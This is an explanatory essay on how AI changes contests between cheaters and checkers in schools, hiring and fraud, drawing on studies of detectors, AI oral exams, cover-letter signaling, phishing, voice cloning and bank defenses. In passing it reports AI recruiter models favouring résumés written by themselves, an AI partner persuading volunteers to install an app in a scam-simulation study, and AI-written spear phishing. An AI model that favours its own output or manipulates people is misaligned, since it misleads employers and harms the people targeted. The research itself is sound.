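As cheats learn to evade a detector, honest students make up a larger share of those it flags, even if its error rate on honest essays stays the same. With 100 cheats, a flag is strong evidence, but with 10 it is about as likely to fall on an honest student as on a cheat. In the last row, a flag is even weaker evidence.

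The best detectors now wrongly flag far fewer than 1 percent of human texts. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram, at a standard setting, flagged none of the 1,992 human passages. But with a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be about 0.15 percent, which would mean 300 false flags a year at a university that checks 200,000 essays. The risk also accumulates over a degree. At a 1 percent error rate, a student who hands in 40 honest essays has a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

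False flags probably aren't independent, because the same person's style may trigger a detector repeatedly. Scarfe and colleagues cite evidence that earlier detectors flagged non-native writers of English more often than native ones. Karr and colleagues found higher scores for texts with more long words and academic vocabulary, though their sample mixed human and AI writing. They also found that Pangram flagged 27 percent of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and 2 percent of chemistry abstracts, and they warn that a single policy for all subjects could be unfair to the humanities. That conclusion is shaky because Pangram flagged no abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in any field, which suggests the theologians may have used more AI.

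Fear of an accusation also affects how students behave. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 42 percent said it made them less likely to use AI, down from 53 percent a year earlier. Universities may welcome some of that caution, but one student described avoiding certain words in case they triggered a detector, and another worried constantly despite never having used AI to write an assignment. A student who has done nothing wrong can't prove it with the essay that raised the suspicion.

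Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first set a limit on the rate of false accusations and then adjust its detector to stay below it. The detector Pangram could meet a limit of 0.5 percent and still catch nearly all the AI text in their sample. Karr and colleagues would also require a human review of the student's drafts before any punishment. This review protects honest students better but takes staff time, while the detector costs only a few cents per essay.

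### Watching the work happen

A school can avoid much of this by testing students in a supervised room without internet access, where the examiner doesn't have to infer who wrote the answers. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey of British university students, 65 percent agreed that their assessment had changed a lot in response to AI, up from 56 percent a year earlier, though the changes included assignments that allow AI as well as stricter exams.

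Supervised exams need rooms and staff, and they are harder on students whose health or responsibilities make it difficult to attend. They also test less, because students can't do three weeks of research in three hours, and a closed-book exam would have kept Ipeirotis and Rizakos from asking the detailed questions they wanted to ask about projects.

Schools can check drafting records while still letting students work at home. A word processor's revision history can show whether an essay grew over several days or was pasted in all at once, and an honest student can use it to answer an accusation. But a patient cheat can retype an AI-written essay with pauses and corrections, and an AI agent could do the typing. The examiner then has to judge whether the history is genuine, which again depends on facts outside the document.

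### Exams by conversation

Oral exams are harder to fake because the examiner can follow up on each answer. Fortune (March 2026) reported that some American instructors were returning to them. The main obstacle is time. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) cites a course in which examining 40 students took 20 hours. Human examiners are also inconsistent. In another study the paper cites, 28 people graded beginners' programming work with the same scoring guide and hardly agreed.

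Ipeirotis and Rizakos had AI conduct the final exam for 73 students in two terms. A voice agent asked each student about their own project and then about a case from the course. Three AI models graded the transcript separately, read one another's reasoning and revised their scores. At full price, a 30-minute exam costs about $3.40, compared with $25 for two human graders paid $25 an hour. Writing a new exam takes a teacher four to eight hours, regardless of the number of students.

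In the first version, the agent asked several questions at once in 31 percent of its questioning turns. That share fell to 11 percent after the developers added a software check. The agent was also supposed to choose a case at random, but it chose the same one in six of the first seven exams, so early students could have told their friends what to prepare. The developers then moved the random choice into ordinary code.

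After revising their scores, the three models agreed exactly on 74 percent of scores in the first term and 86 percent in the second. This shows consistency, but all three could be making the same mistake, and no independent experts have graded the same exams without seeing the AI's scores. About two-thirds of students in each term thought the exam tested their real understanding, but in the second term 63 percent found it more stressful than a written exam, and only 56 percent thought the examiner was fair.

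Students took these oral exams at home and had to record themselves on a webcam. A fluent speaker could still cheat by repeating answers that a second AI supplied through an earpiece, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos know of no sure way to prevent this. As AI coaching gets faster, an unsupervised oral exam could become as easy to cheat on as an unsupervised essay.

Challen and Zilles tried a typed version at the University of Illinois, ending with a supervised pilot that cost about 25 cents per student in a class of only 11. One AI agent interviews the student while a second, hidden agent holds the answers, grades the conversation and tells the first what to ask next. Because the interviewer doesn't have the answers, the student can't trick it into revealing them.

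To test the system, the researchers had AI models play both honest students and cheats. A model playing an ignorant student kept showing real knowledge of the subject, so they invented a scientific procedure that no model could have read about. All six simulated cheats then got the lowest grade. This is encouraging but not independent evidence, because the researchers had revised the system until it passed. Transcripts from the real class showed that the grader could give students credit for ideas the interviewer had introduced.

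Conversation also favors people who can put their thoughts into words quickly. One international student at NYU said the difficulty was often expressing ideas in English under pressure rather than knowing the material. Students with a stutter may have similar trouble. But some students with anxiety found the AI examiner less stressful than their usual exams. Ipeirotis and Rizakos didn't test whether scores were fair across groups. They recommend adjustable pacing, practice runs and a text version. These would matter most to students writing in a second language, whose work detectors may also be more likely to flag.

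### Allowing AI or banning it

A school can also make authorship less important by allowing AI. Stephenson and Armstrong recommend using some assessments that exclude AI and others that expect students to use it. The second kind can test whether a student asks good questions and catches the AI's errors, but teachers learn little from it about how well the student writes alone.

Rules that allow some uses of AI and forbid others are the hardest to enforce. If students may use AI to polish an essay but not to draft it, the school needs to tell the two apart, and detectors often flag both. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) concludes that academic conferences currently cannot enforce a similar rule for reviewers. Ipeirotis and Rizakos suggest adding a short oral check to every written assignment, which would cost roughly $1 for ten minutes.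 Students could then use any tools they liked, provided they could explain what they handed in.

In September 2026, the two largest American school districts announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI. New York City announced a ban in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). Teachers can enforce such rules in class. For homework, a ban makes the rule clearer but doesn't make AI text easier to detect, so its effect will depend on how much graded work schools move into the classroom.

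### What a successful cheat gains

A student whose AI-written work goes undetected may still learn less. In a collection that had grown to 1,686 papers, Walker and colleagues found 52 studies that could show cause and effect, and they conclude that having AI produce the work can reduce learning. In one experiment, Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In another study, American college students who mainly had AI draft their essays wrote better ones while they had access to it, but lost that advantage when they later wrote an essay unaided.

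Using AI for explanations, practice or feedback has a better but mixed record. Some American college students who learned unfamiliar material with ordinary chatbots did better on later tests without AI, while several other studies of AI tutors and hints found no benefit. A complete ban would prevent helpful uses as well as harmful ones. The evidence is especially thin for the children these bans affect, since only five of the studies of students' AI use took place in American schools. The review also doesn't establish whether learning gains last for months or years.

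The programmer Glyph argues in *Adversarial Communication* (2026) that students who cheat with AI "will win the battle and lose the war". That is plausible for a nursing student who will soon need to calculate doses without help, but less so for someone taking a compulsory course in a subject they will never use again, who may want only the grade.

Cheating with AI can also hurt honest students. One student in the British survey complained that others who used AI were getting higher marks without doing their own work. If teachers grade on a curve, each student who gets away with cheating pushes someone else's grade down. If enough students cheat, employers can no longer learn much from a good grade about what a graduate can do, just as AI is making cover letters less informative.

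## Hiring: when a good application no longer shows a good applicant

Employers read cover letters much as teachers read essays, for evidence of ability. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how such evidence can be useful even if it has no value in itself, as long as able people can produce it more easily than others. Employers can then treat it as a signal, something visible from which they infer a hidden quality.

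Suppose a job is worth $100 to whoever gets it, and the employer hires people who send a five-paragraph letter tailored to the job. Each paragraph costs a strong applicant $10 of time. It costs a weak applicant $25, because they have to look up what the strong applicant already knows. The strong applicant spends $50 to gain $100, but the weak one would spend $125, so they don't apply. The employer can therefore trust that anyone who sends the letter is a strong applicant.

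If AI cuts the cost of writing to $1 a paragraph for everyone, both strong and weak applicants will send the letter, which used to identify a strong applicant with certainty. If 20 of every 100 applicants are strong, an employer who chooses someone because of the letter now has a 20 percent chance of finding a strong one, the same as picking at random. The employer can still use prices, references and work history.

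Asking for a longer letter helps only if strong applicants still have an advantage in writing it. If AI cuts the cost of a paragraph to $8 for strong applicants and $10 for weak ones, the employer must ask for eleven paragraphs to deter the weak ones. Strong applicants then spend $88 instead of $50. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) derives this effect in a formal model. Companies that sell AI tools can profit from improving them for weak applicants, because strong applicants then buy more help to stand out.

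### Tailored proposals on a freelance marketplace

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) looks for Spence's mechanism on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short online jobs. Applicants name a price and write a brief proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs, most paying $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the website added its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Employers can't see which applicants use that tool.

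To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had an AI model score proposals on nine questions. Five asked whether the applicant had engaged with this particular job, such as by showing they understood its goal. The other four covered general matters such as relevant experience and clear English. The first five counted double, and a proposal nearly identical to another by the same applicant got zero on all five. Total scores ran from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's scores were as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other. The researchers measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged only a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

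| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the website's AI tool) |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as a typical step up in score (one standard deviation) | $26 | $15 |
| Proposals that took more time | Scored higher | Scored higher without the tool, lower with it |
| Higher score predicts a job completed with five stars | Yes | No |

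Before ChatGPT, applicants whose proposals scored highest won jobs nearly four times as often as the average applicant. By 2024, the hiring rate was about the same at every score. Scores varied more than before, but they no longer predicted who would do the job well. The time an applicant spent on a proposal still did, but employers can't see that.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found a similar change in 5 million cover letters from the same website. They measured tailoring by counting keywords that a letter shared with the job post. After the AI tool arrived, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 51 percent. Weaker writers improved their letters most. The study also found some evidence that access to the tool won applicants more replies at first, but the effect faded after two months.

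### Strong applicants lose to weak ones

These comparisons don't show whom employers would have hired without AI, because AI also changed the coding work itself. Galdin and Silbert therefore estimated a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The average winning price fell by 5 percent. Workers as a group were 4 percent worse off, even though they no longer spent time on proposals. Employers were less than 1 percent better off, because lower prices more than made up for hiring less able people.

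In offense-defense terms, applicants are the attackers and the employer is the defender. But applicants also compete with one another, and in this simulation weak applicants gained mostly at the expense of strong ones. An employer who pays a fixed salary wouldn't get the 5 percent discount and would probably lose too. The simulation assumes that proposals have become worthless, but in 2024 employers still gave them some weight.

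The losses depend on how workers' ability relates to what they charge. On Freelancer.com, abler workers tended to have higher costs, so competing on price favored the less able. If the best workers had also been the cheapest, employers could have found many of them by price alone. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found signs of the same shift toward price on Upwork, another freelance website. After ChatGPT's release, workers' profiles mattered less and their hourly rates mattered more in the job categories most exposed to AI. Lost signals could explain this, but clients may also care less about skill when AI can do part of the work.

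In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues asked 137 Dutch university students to write cover letters for graduate jobs at one of four multinational companies, and let some of them use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies gave the ChatGPT group's letters higher grades, and weaker applicants gained most. But the recruiters were no more likely to want to interview students in that group, because they cared most about motivation and clarity, which hadn't improved. The students used GPT-3.5 in spring 2024, and a current model might write a more convincing account of someone's motivation. In a second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at telling which letters involved AI.

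AI can also make applications more useful when applicants have little reason to exaggerate. Galdin and Silbert suggest that in a less crowded market, people could use AI to explain what kind of job they want. On Freelancer.com, where the average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 after, most applicants need to look better than everyone else.

### Letting AI read the applications

An employer with 63 proposals to read may hand them to an AI model, but the model can prefer AI writing even when it is no better. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI tools were common. Several models wrote their own versions of the résumés and then acted as recruiters. Most preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations,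 candidates who used the same model as the recruiter were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés.

That test used models from around the time of GPT-4o, so its exact figures are out of date. The problem seems to persist, though. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports favoritism regardless of candidates' quality. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) also found that polishing a resume with AI was among the changes most likely to make a model's verdict unstable, even though the candidate's competence stayed the same.

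Xu and colleagues reduced the bias by 17 to 63 percent by telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé or by combining several models' votes. But neither fix makes a good application a reliable sign of a good applicant again. An applicant who guesses which model the employer uses can run drafts through it and submit the one it scores highest, just as a forger can test a fake on a copy of the buyer's classifier.

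Employers also need to recheck their software whenever the model changes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models with pairs of résumés designed to reveal racial discrimination and found that the direction of the bias had reversed between model generations. The paper also describes a June 2026 ruling that Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't establish that the claims are true.

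### Interviews conducted by AI

An interviewer can ask for details that a polished letter leaves out, but interviewing every applicant takes a lot of time. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested whether AI could conduct the interviews, using a field experiment with 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Everyone then took a standardized test, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

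The firm offered jobs to 9.73 percent of applicants in the AI group and 8.70 percent in the human group, so the AI group's rate was 12 percent higher. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 percent more likely to start work and 17 percent more likely to stay at least a month. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, about 60 percent of the firm's recruiters had predicted worse interviews in the AI group.

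Among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6 percent more likely to be in the job a month later. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revised version of the paper, add that the people hired were no less productive. These results count against the explanation that recruiters were more lenient toward people they hadn't interviewed themselves, since leniency should have produced worse hires. Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gain largely to the AI following the interview guide more consistently than a large staff of recruiters, while still responding to each applicant.

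Given a choice, 78 percent of applicants picked the AI interviewer, and those who did had lower test scores on average. Reports of gender discrimination were less common with the AI, at 3.3 percent compared with 6 percent. But 5 percent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7 percent of AI interviews had technical problems.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, cautions that the experiment covered one provider, one labor market and one type of job. Jabarian also took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended, though the researchers had registered their plan in advance. Applicants in a remote interview can also get answers from an AI, as students can in an oral exam at home. This problem may grow with time, and the interview would then start to lose its value in the same way as the letter.

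### What can replace the letter

An applicant's record is the easiest replacement. In the study by Cui and colleagues, employers began to rely slightly more on past reviews, which AI can't write for an applicant as easily as it can write a letter. This favors established workers. In Galdin and Silbert's later data, 84 percent of applicants had never won a job on the website, so they had no record there.

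In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) explain why employers may rely more on credentials and work history. If some applicants are much better than others at using AI to polish an application letter, a strong letter may reflect that skill instead of fitness for the job. As these differences grow, the best hiring rule in their model comes close to using these records alone. They propose hiring people with strong records without asking for a letter, and giving some of the others an optional, demanding way to qualify. This would also spare many applicants from writing uninformative letters. Qian and Yu describe a related model by Ashlagi and colleagues in which a fairly cheap extra test restores the chances of good applicants who lack experience.

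Referrals are harder to fake because a colleague who recommends someone risks their own reputation. But referrals shut out people who don't know anyone at the company, often including recent immigrants and people from families without professional contacts.

A work sample tests the relevant skill more directly, but applicants can use AI on one they complete at home, as students can on homework. Supervision helps. If a supervised task costs a strong applicant $30 of effort and a weak one $110, the weak applicant has no reason to attempt it for a job worth $100 to them, however easy letters become to write. In Vaccari's model, enough supervised testing lets employers identify strong applicants without letters. A smaller increase can leave employers with less information than before, because the seller of AI tools may respond by switching from strong customers to weak ones.

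Supervised tasks and live interviews exclude people who can't travel or get time off. Even an interview from home loses most applicants if it takes long enough. *Better Together* (2025) describes a 30-to-40-minute AI interview that only about a quarter of those invited completed, and points out that finishing one may show a stronger interest in the job. The time required therefore works as a signal in Spence's sense, but it can also screen out a good applicant who has children to look after or a dozen other applications to finish.

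None of these tests helps if the person who passes isn't the person who will do the job. The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026) reports that the technology news organization's advertisement for a single remote position attracted AI-written applications, an impersonator and a recruiter scam. One advertisement can't show how common impostors are. Meeting finalists in person and checking their identity documents would stop many of them, but would make it harder for honest applicants who live far away to get hired.

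A paid trial lets the employer see how an applicant does the work, which is why Galdin and Silbert suggest short exploratory contracts. The cost matters most for small jobs. Paying 63 applicants $20 an hour for a two-hour trial would cost $2,520, while the average winning bid on Freelancer.com was about $108. Even trials for three finalists would cost $120. For a permanent job, three such trials would cost very little compared with a year's salary, but applicants who already work full time may be unable to take part.

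## Fraud and forgery: phishing, cloned voices and faked records

Swindlers fail far more often than they succeed, so their profits depend heavily on what each attempt costs. An attempt is worth making if the chance of success times the amount stolen exceeds the cost. Suppose a tailored message has a 1 percent chance of bringing in $400. It brings in $4 on average, so a swindler would lose $1 by paying someone $5 to write it, but would make $3.95 if AI wrote it for five cents.

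AI can also make messages more convincing and help swindlers find more victims, but the lower cost matters even without those gains. A swindler who spends $5 a message needs one success in 80 attempts to break even, but at five cents a message, one in 8,000 is enough. Swindlers who pay human writers have to pick victims who are unusually rich or trusting, but with AI they can afford to write to everyone.

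Small-time criminals seem to use AI mainly to reach more people. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, found that members mostly used text and image generators for low-level fraud and get-rich-quick schemes. These schemes earn very little per attempt, and many needed automation to be profitable even before AI chatbots. A typical one still brings in a few hundred dollars a week.

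A scam that needs a long conversation costs more to run, because the swindler also has to talk to people who will never pay. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), which examines whether AI models will run a fake delivery-fee scam, points out that such a scheme is profitable only if the AI is very cheap, a high share of people pay, or the few who pay hand over a lot.

Romance scams have large payoffs but take weeks of work. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia force trafficked people to befriend victims online and steer them toward fake investments. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and mapped one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87 percent of the staff did the scripted chatting. Senior staff took over to get the money, a step insiders considered too important to leave to AI.

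The researchers then tested whether AI could do the chatting. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, not knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18 percent. The sample was small, the two partners recommended different apps, and the humans had only six hours of training. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. But an AI would only need to match human scammers to make some unprofitable scams profitable. If a month of chatting costs $200 in labor and one person in 100 pays $10,000, the scam loses an average of $100 per person targeted. If AI cuts the cost to $5, the scam makes an average of $95 per person.

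### How well AI-written phishing works

Phishing messages imitate trustworthy sources to get the reader's password or money. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) tested emails on 101 people. The click rate was 12 percent in the control group. It was 54 percent for emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient, and the same for emails that AI had researched and written on its own. With only about 25 people in each group, the true rates could easily differ from these by 20 points.

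A much larger trial found a smaller effect. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university. A program searched the web for each employee's email address, summarized what it found about the person and wrote an email based on that summary. For comparison, a senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 personalized emails.

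| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Personalized by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Personalized by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

In a study by Czybik and colleagues, personalizing emails with AI raised clicks by about 70 percent among people who had information about them online. The researchers conclude that personalization nearly tripled clicks, but that overstates the effect, because everyone who got a personalized email had information online, while most people who got a generic one did not. The 70 percent estimate instead uses the roughly 600 people with information online who got generic emails, about 6 percent of whom clicked.

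The human's emails still did more than twice as well as the AI's, unlike in the earlier study. One likely reason is that Czybik and colleagues used small models that a criminal could run privately. In an informal test, ChatGPT wrote better profiles. The small models also did worse when given more material. Among employees with the most information online, only 6.3 percent clicked, compared with over 12 percent of the others. The AI tended to paraphrase long profiles until few specific details remained, though people with a large public presence may also be warier. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), readers rated 35 AI-written emails and found the more personalized ones less suspicious.

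Each AI email cost less than three cents, or about 30 cents per click, while seven minutes of human work at $20 an hour costs $2.33, or nearly $10 per click. If one in ten people who clicked on an AI email then lost $400, each email sent would earn $4 on average, as in the example above. But the trial measured only clicks, and a victim still has to enter a password or send money before the swindler gains anything.

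In a separate test, the university's spam filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. The researchers note that it could have caught many more by looking for sender names that the campaign reused. AI can reword every email for almost nothing, but the sender still needs accounts, servers and web addresses. A large email provider can notice when an unfamiliar address suddenly writes to thousands of its users, which gives it an advantage over a filter that judges one message at a time.

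### Cloned voices and generated faces

A scammer can now copy someone's voice from a recording and use it to ask a relative or employee for money. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80 percent of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, listeners were right about 60 percent of the time, slightly better than guessing.

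People's accuracy at detecting cloned voices varies widely with the voices and the listeners. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), many studies found accuracy between 60 and 80 percent, but in one, people recognized a clone of a familiar professor's voice as fake only 37 percent of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners judged 16 clips of scam calls and did worse than chance. They treated pauses, hesitation and emotion as signs of a real person, but current software can imitate all three.

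People in these experiments know to listen for fakes. A father who hears his daughter crying on the phone is probably less careful. But unlike people listening to a recording, he can ask the caller something only his daughter would know.

People already had trouble telling real faces from AI-generated ones in 2022. In a study that year by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, 315 participants who tried to do so were right 48 percent of the time. Detection software can do better, but forgers can also use it to test their fakes.

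Banks that let customers open accounts by video can't rely on the picture alone. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, warns of "selfie injections", in which a fraudster feeds fake images into an identity check. The bank can respond by checking that the video came from the phone's camera, a test that a more realistic face doesn't help to pass.

### What official losses reveal about AI

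In 2025, Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, 26 percent more than in 2024. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 of about a million complaints as AI-related. Those AI-related complaints account for $893 million, or 4 percent of the losses, including $632 million lost to investment scams. Companies lost $30 million to AI-related scams in which criminals posed as executives or suppliers, about 1 percent of all losses to that kind of fraud. Scams that used a cloned voice to imitate a loved one in distress took a little over $5 million.

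The true share could be much higher, because victims who don't notice the AI can't report it. The FBI says the gap between AI-related investment losses and total investment losses of more than $8 billion shows that many victims don't realize AI was involved. But the gap would also exist if most of those scams didn't use AI. Some complaints labeled AI-related may involve human swindlers who advertised a fake AI trading program. The FBI only began using the label in 2025, so its figures can't show a trend yet.

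Most fraud of any kind also goes unreported. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) cites a US Federal Trade Commission estimate that fraud may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024.

British banks sort losses by type of scam, which gives indirect evidence about AI. These are the 2025 figures for scams in which victims sent the money themselves:

| Scam | Losses | Compared with earlier years |
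|---|---|---|
| Posing as bank staff or police | £55.5 million | Lowest since 2020 |
| Fake invoices and changed payment details | £41.3 million | Lowest since 2020 |
| Other impersonation | £36.9 million | Lowest since 2020 |
| Posing as the victim's boss | £5.6 million | Lowest since 2021 |
| Investment | £221.5 million | Highest on record |
| Goods that never arrive | £118.1 million | Highest on record |
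| Fees paid in advance for something that never comes | £58.4 million | Highest on record |
| Romance | £39.2 million | Highest on record |

Cloned voices should be most useful for impersonation, yet losses to impersonation were low in 2025. Criminals may still have been using clones while banks' defenses improved faster. AI may have contributed more to investment and romance scams, where a swindler has to win someone's trust over weeks. But victims can take years to discover these frauds, which means many of the 2025 cases began before then. Better protection against impersonation may also have pushed criminals toward other scams. These figures don't measure how much would have been lost without AI.

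### What a bank can see

A customer who gets a message about a blocked account cannot tell from the text alone whether the bank sent it. The bank has more information, because it knows how the customer usually spends money, which phone they use and where a payment is going. Even a fraudster who writes a perfect message still has to move the money through accounts that banks can watch.

Suppose someone logs in from a new phone at 3 a.m. and sends £5,000 to an account that opened last week and has since received money from a dozen strangers. The bank can stop the payment without seeing the phishing email. Anomaly detection software detects such departures from normal behavior, and it improves as banks share what they know about suspicious accounts.

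Banks do well against thieves who make payments without the customer's permission. According to UK Finance, banks stopped 70 pence of every £1 that these thieves tried to take in 2025. Losses through online, mobile and telephone banking fell by 27 percent, even though the number of cases rose by 11 percent. Card fraud fell from 8.4 pence per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7 pence in 2025. Thieves compensated by taking smaller amounts from more people. The average loss per case of card fraud dropped from £410 in 2015 to £158, while the number of cases reached a record.

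The bank's advantage shrinks when a swindler persuades the customer to make the payment. As *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* explains, the password, device and timing then all look normal. The bank can still check the destination. British banks compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account, which helps if the customer means to pay a solicitor but has a criminal's account number. The check doesn't help when the customer means to pay an investment company that is itself fraudulent, because the names match. Such scams often start with small payments, so the later, larger ones may not look unusual.

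Warnings have the same weakness. British mobile networks can send banks real-time signals about possible scams, and some phones have software that checks calls for signs of a scam and warns the owner. A warning can give a frightened person a reason to hang up, but it does much less for someone who has trusted an online friend for three months. UK Finance says that people who believe in an investment are likely to pay regardless of warnings.

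How hard banks try to stop scams also depends on who bears the loss. British banks must reimburse many customers who are tricked into paying swindlers, and victims got back 88 percent of covered losses in the rules' first year. In the United States, a Senate investigation found that the three largest banks behind the payment service Zelle reimbursed victims of such scams only 12 percent of the time in 2023. An American bank therefore has less to gain from stopping a payment its customer insists on making.

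### Defenses that ignore appearances

With a passkey, people don't have to judge whether a login page is real. A passkey is a secret key that stays on the user's device and works with only one web address. When the user logs in, the site sends a random number and the device signs it with the key. A fake site has a different address, so the device won't sign, even if the page is a perfect copy.

One-time codes don't have this protection, because a victim can type the code into a fake site or read it to a caller. UK Finance reports that criminals commonly steal card access this way. Passkeys fail when a site offers an easier way in. If a help desk lets in customers who say they have lost their phones, an attacker can pose as one. Malicious software can also take over an account after the real owner logs in. A passkey can't protect a customer who logs in to the real bank and sends money to a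 scammer.

The simplest defense against a cloned voice is to hang up and call the person on a number you already have. The quality of the clone then doesn't matter, because the swindler would have to control the other person's phone line. Some swindlers do this by tricking a phone company into moving the person's number to a SIM card they hold. The FBI received 971 complaints about such swaps in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million. This defense also fails if the victim is too panicked to call back, or dials a number the swindler supplied. It can't expose a fake investment company either, because the swindlers answer the company's phone.

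Provenance is the record of where an item came from and who handled it. A camera or news organization can attach a digital signature to a picture, along with a list of later edits, so that anyone can check its history. This would help an editor assess a war photo, or a shop assess a photo of a broken vase in a refund claim.

But most genuine pictures have no signature, and websites often remove signatures from uploaded files, so a missing signature proves little. A signature also shows only who signed a file, not whether its content is true. Someone could display a fake picture on a good screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its images. AI companies can add hidden watermarks to what their models produce, but forgers can use open-weight models that don't add any.

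### Invented research data

Many people who fake research data get caught because they make mistakes with the numbers. For example, a paper might report that 20 people rated a product on a whole-number scale and that the average was 3.47. That is impossible because the average of 20 whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.05. A forger who invents only the average can easily make this mistake, but will avoid it by having AI generate all 20 ratings and then calculating the average from them.

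In 2023, Italian eye doctors had GPT-4 invent data for a trial comparing two cornea operations. Specialists who examined the data for the journal *Nature* found patients whose names didn't match their sex, too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and no relation between measurements before and after surgery. A forger who knew about these checks could have asked the AI to correct each problem, and current models would probably make fewer of them. This supports Cunningham's guess that AI will help people fake data, as long as reviewers see only the data.

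Reviewers can ask for evidence of where the data came from, such as hospital records or files straight from a laboratory instrument. A dishonest researcher can fake those too, but a hospital can confirm whether it treated the patients. Other scientists can also test the finding itself by repeating the experiment, but this is slow and expensive, and findings from honest research sometimes fail to replicate.

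### Forged documents and leaks

AI can imitate a dead president's prose and produce a convincing image of the handwriting, but it can't change the age of the paper. In 1983, tests on the supposed Hitler diaries found a whitener in the paper that manufacturers only began using after the war. So AI helps forgers most when the buyer or historian sees only a scan.

Buyers also ask who has owned a document, but forgers can tamper with ownership records, which are only as reliable as the people and archives that supply them. In the 1980s and 1990s, the British con man John Drewe planted false papers in museum archives to give fake paintings an ownership history.

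In his 2023 note on online communication, Cunningham estimated that forgeries made up about 10 percent of influential leaks in American politics over the previous 25 years. His list has 17 leaks and two forgeries. One was a set of letters about Iraq buying uranium from Niger, which featured in the American case for invading Iraq. The other was a set of memos about George W. Bush's military service that CBS reported on in 2004.

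False memos were easy to type long before AI, yet forgeries were rare. Cunningham suggests this was because news organizations usually want independent confirmation or a clear account of where a leak came from. The Washington Post, for example, confirmed that the 2016 recording of Donald Trump talking about women was real before publishing it. Making a forgery look more realistic doesn't provide either kind of evidence, so Cunningham expected deepfakes to have little influence on politics.

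The estimate is weak evidence for that forecast. The list is short, it counts a forgery as genuine if nobody has exposed it, and it ends in 2022. Cunningham also considered two other explanations for the low number: convincing forgeries are hard to make, and few people try. AI makes convincing forgeries easier to make. Both forgeries on his list passed through people who seemed reputable, so checking a document's history doesn't always work.

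The argument applies even less to fraud. A forged leak has to convince editors whose rivals will check the story. A swindler can try thousands of people, most of whom have nobody to check a message for them, and needs only a few to believe it. Greater skepticism also hurts honest sources. A whistleblower with a genuine recording may have to prove where it came from, which could reveal who made it.

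## Trade: inspecting goods, proving origin and bargaining

Cunningham lists only one contest under trade, quality checks on goods, and leaves its outcome blank. Buyers and sellers also dispute where goods came from, whether they arrived intact and what they should cost. AI is likely to help a buyer who can examine the goods, but it helps much less when the buyer has only documents or photos.

### Checking the goods

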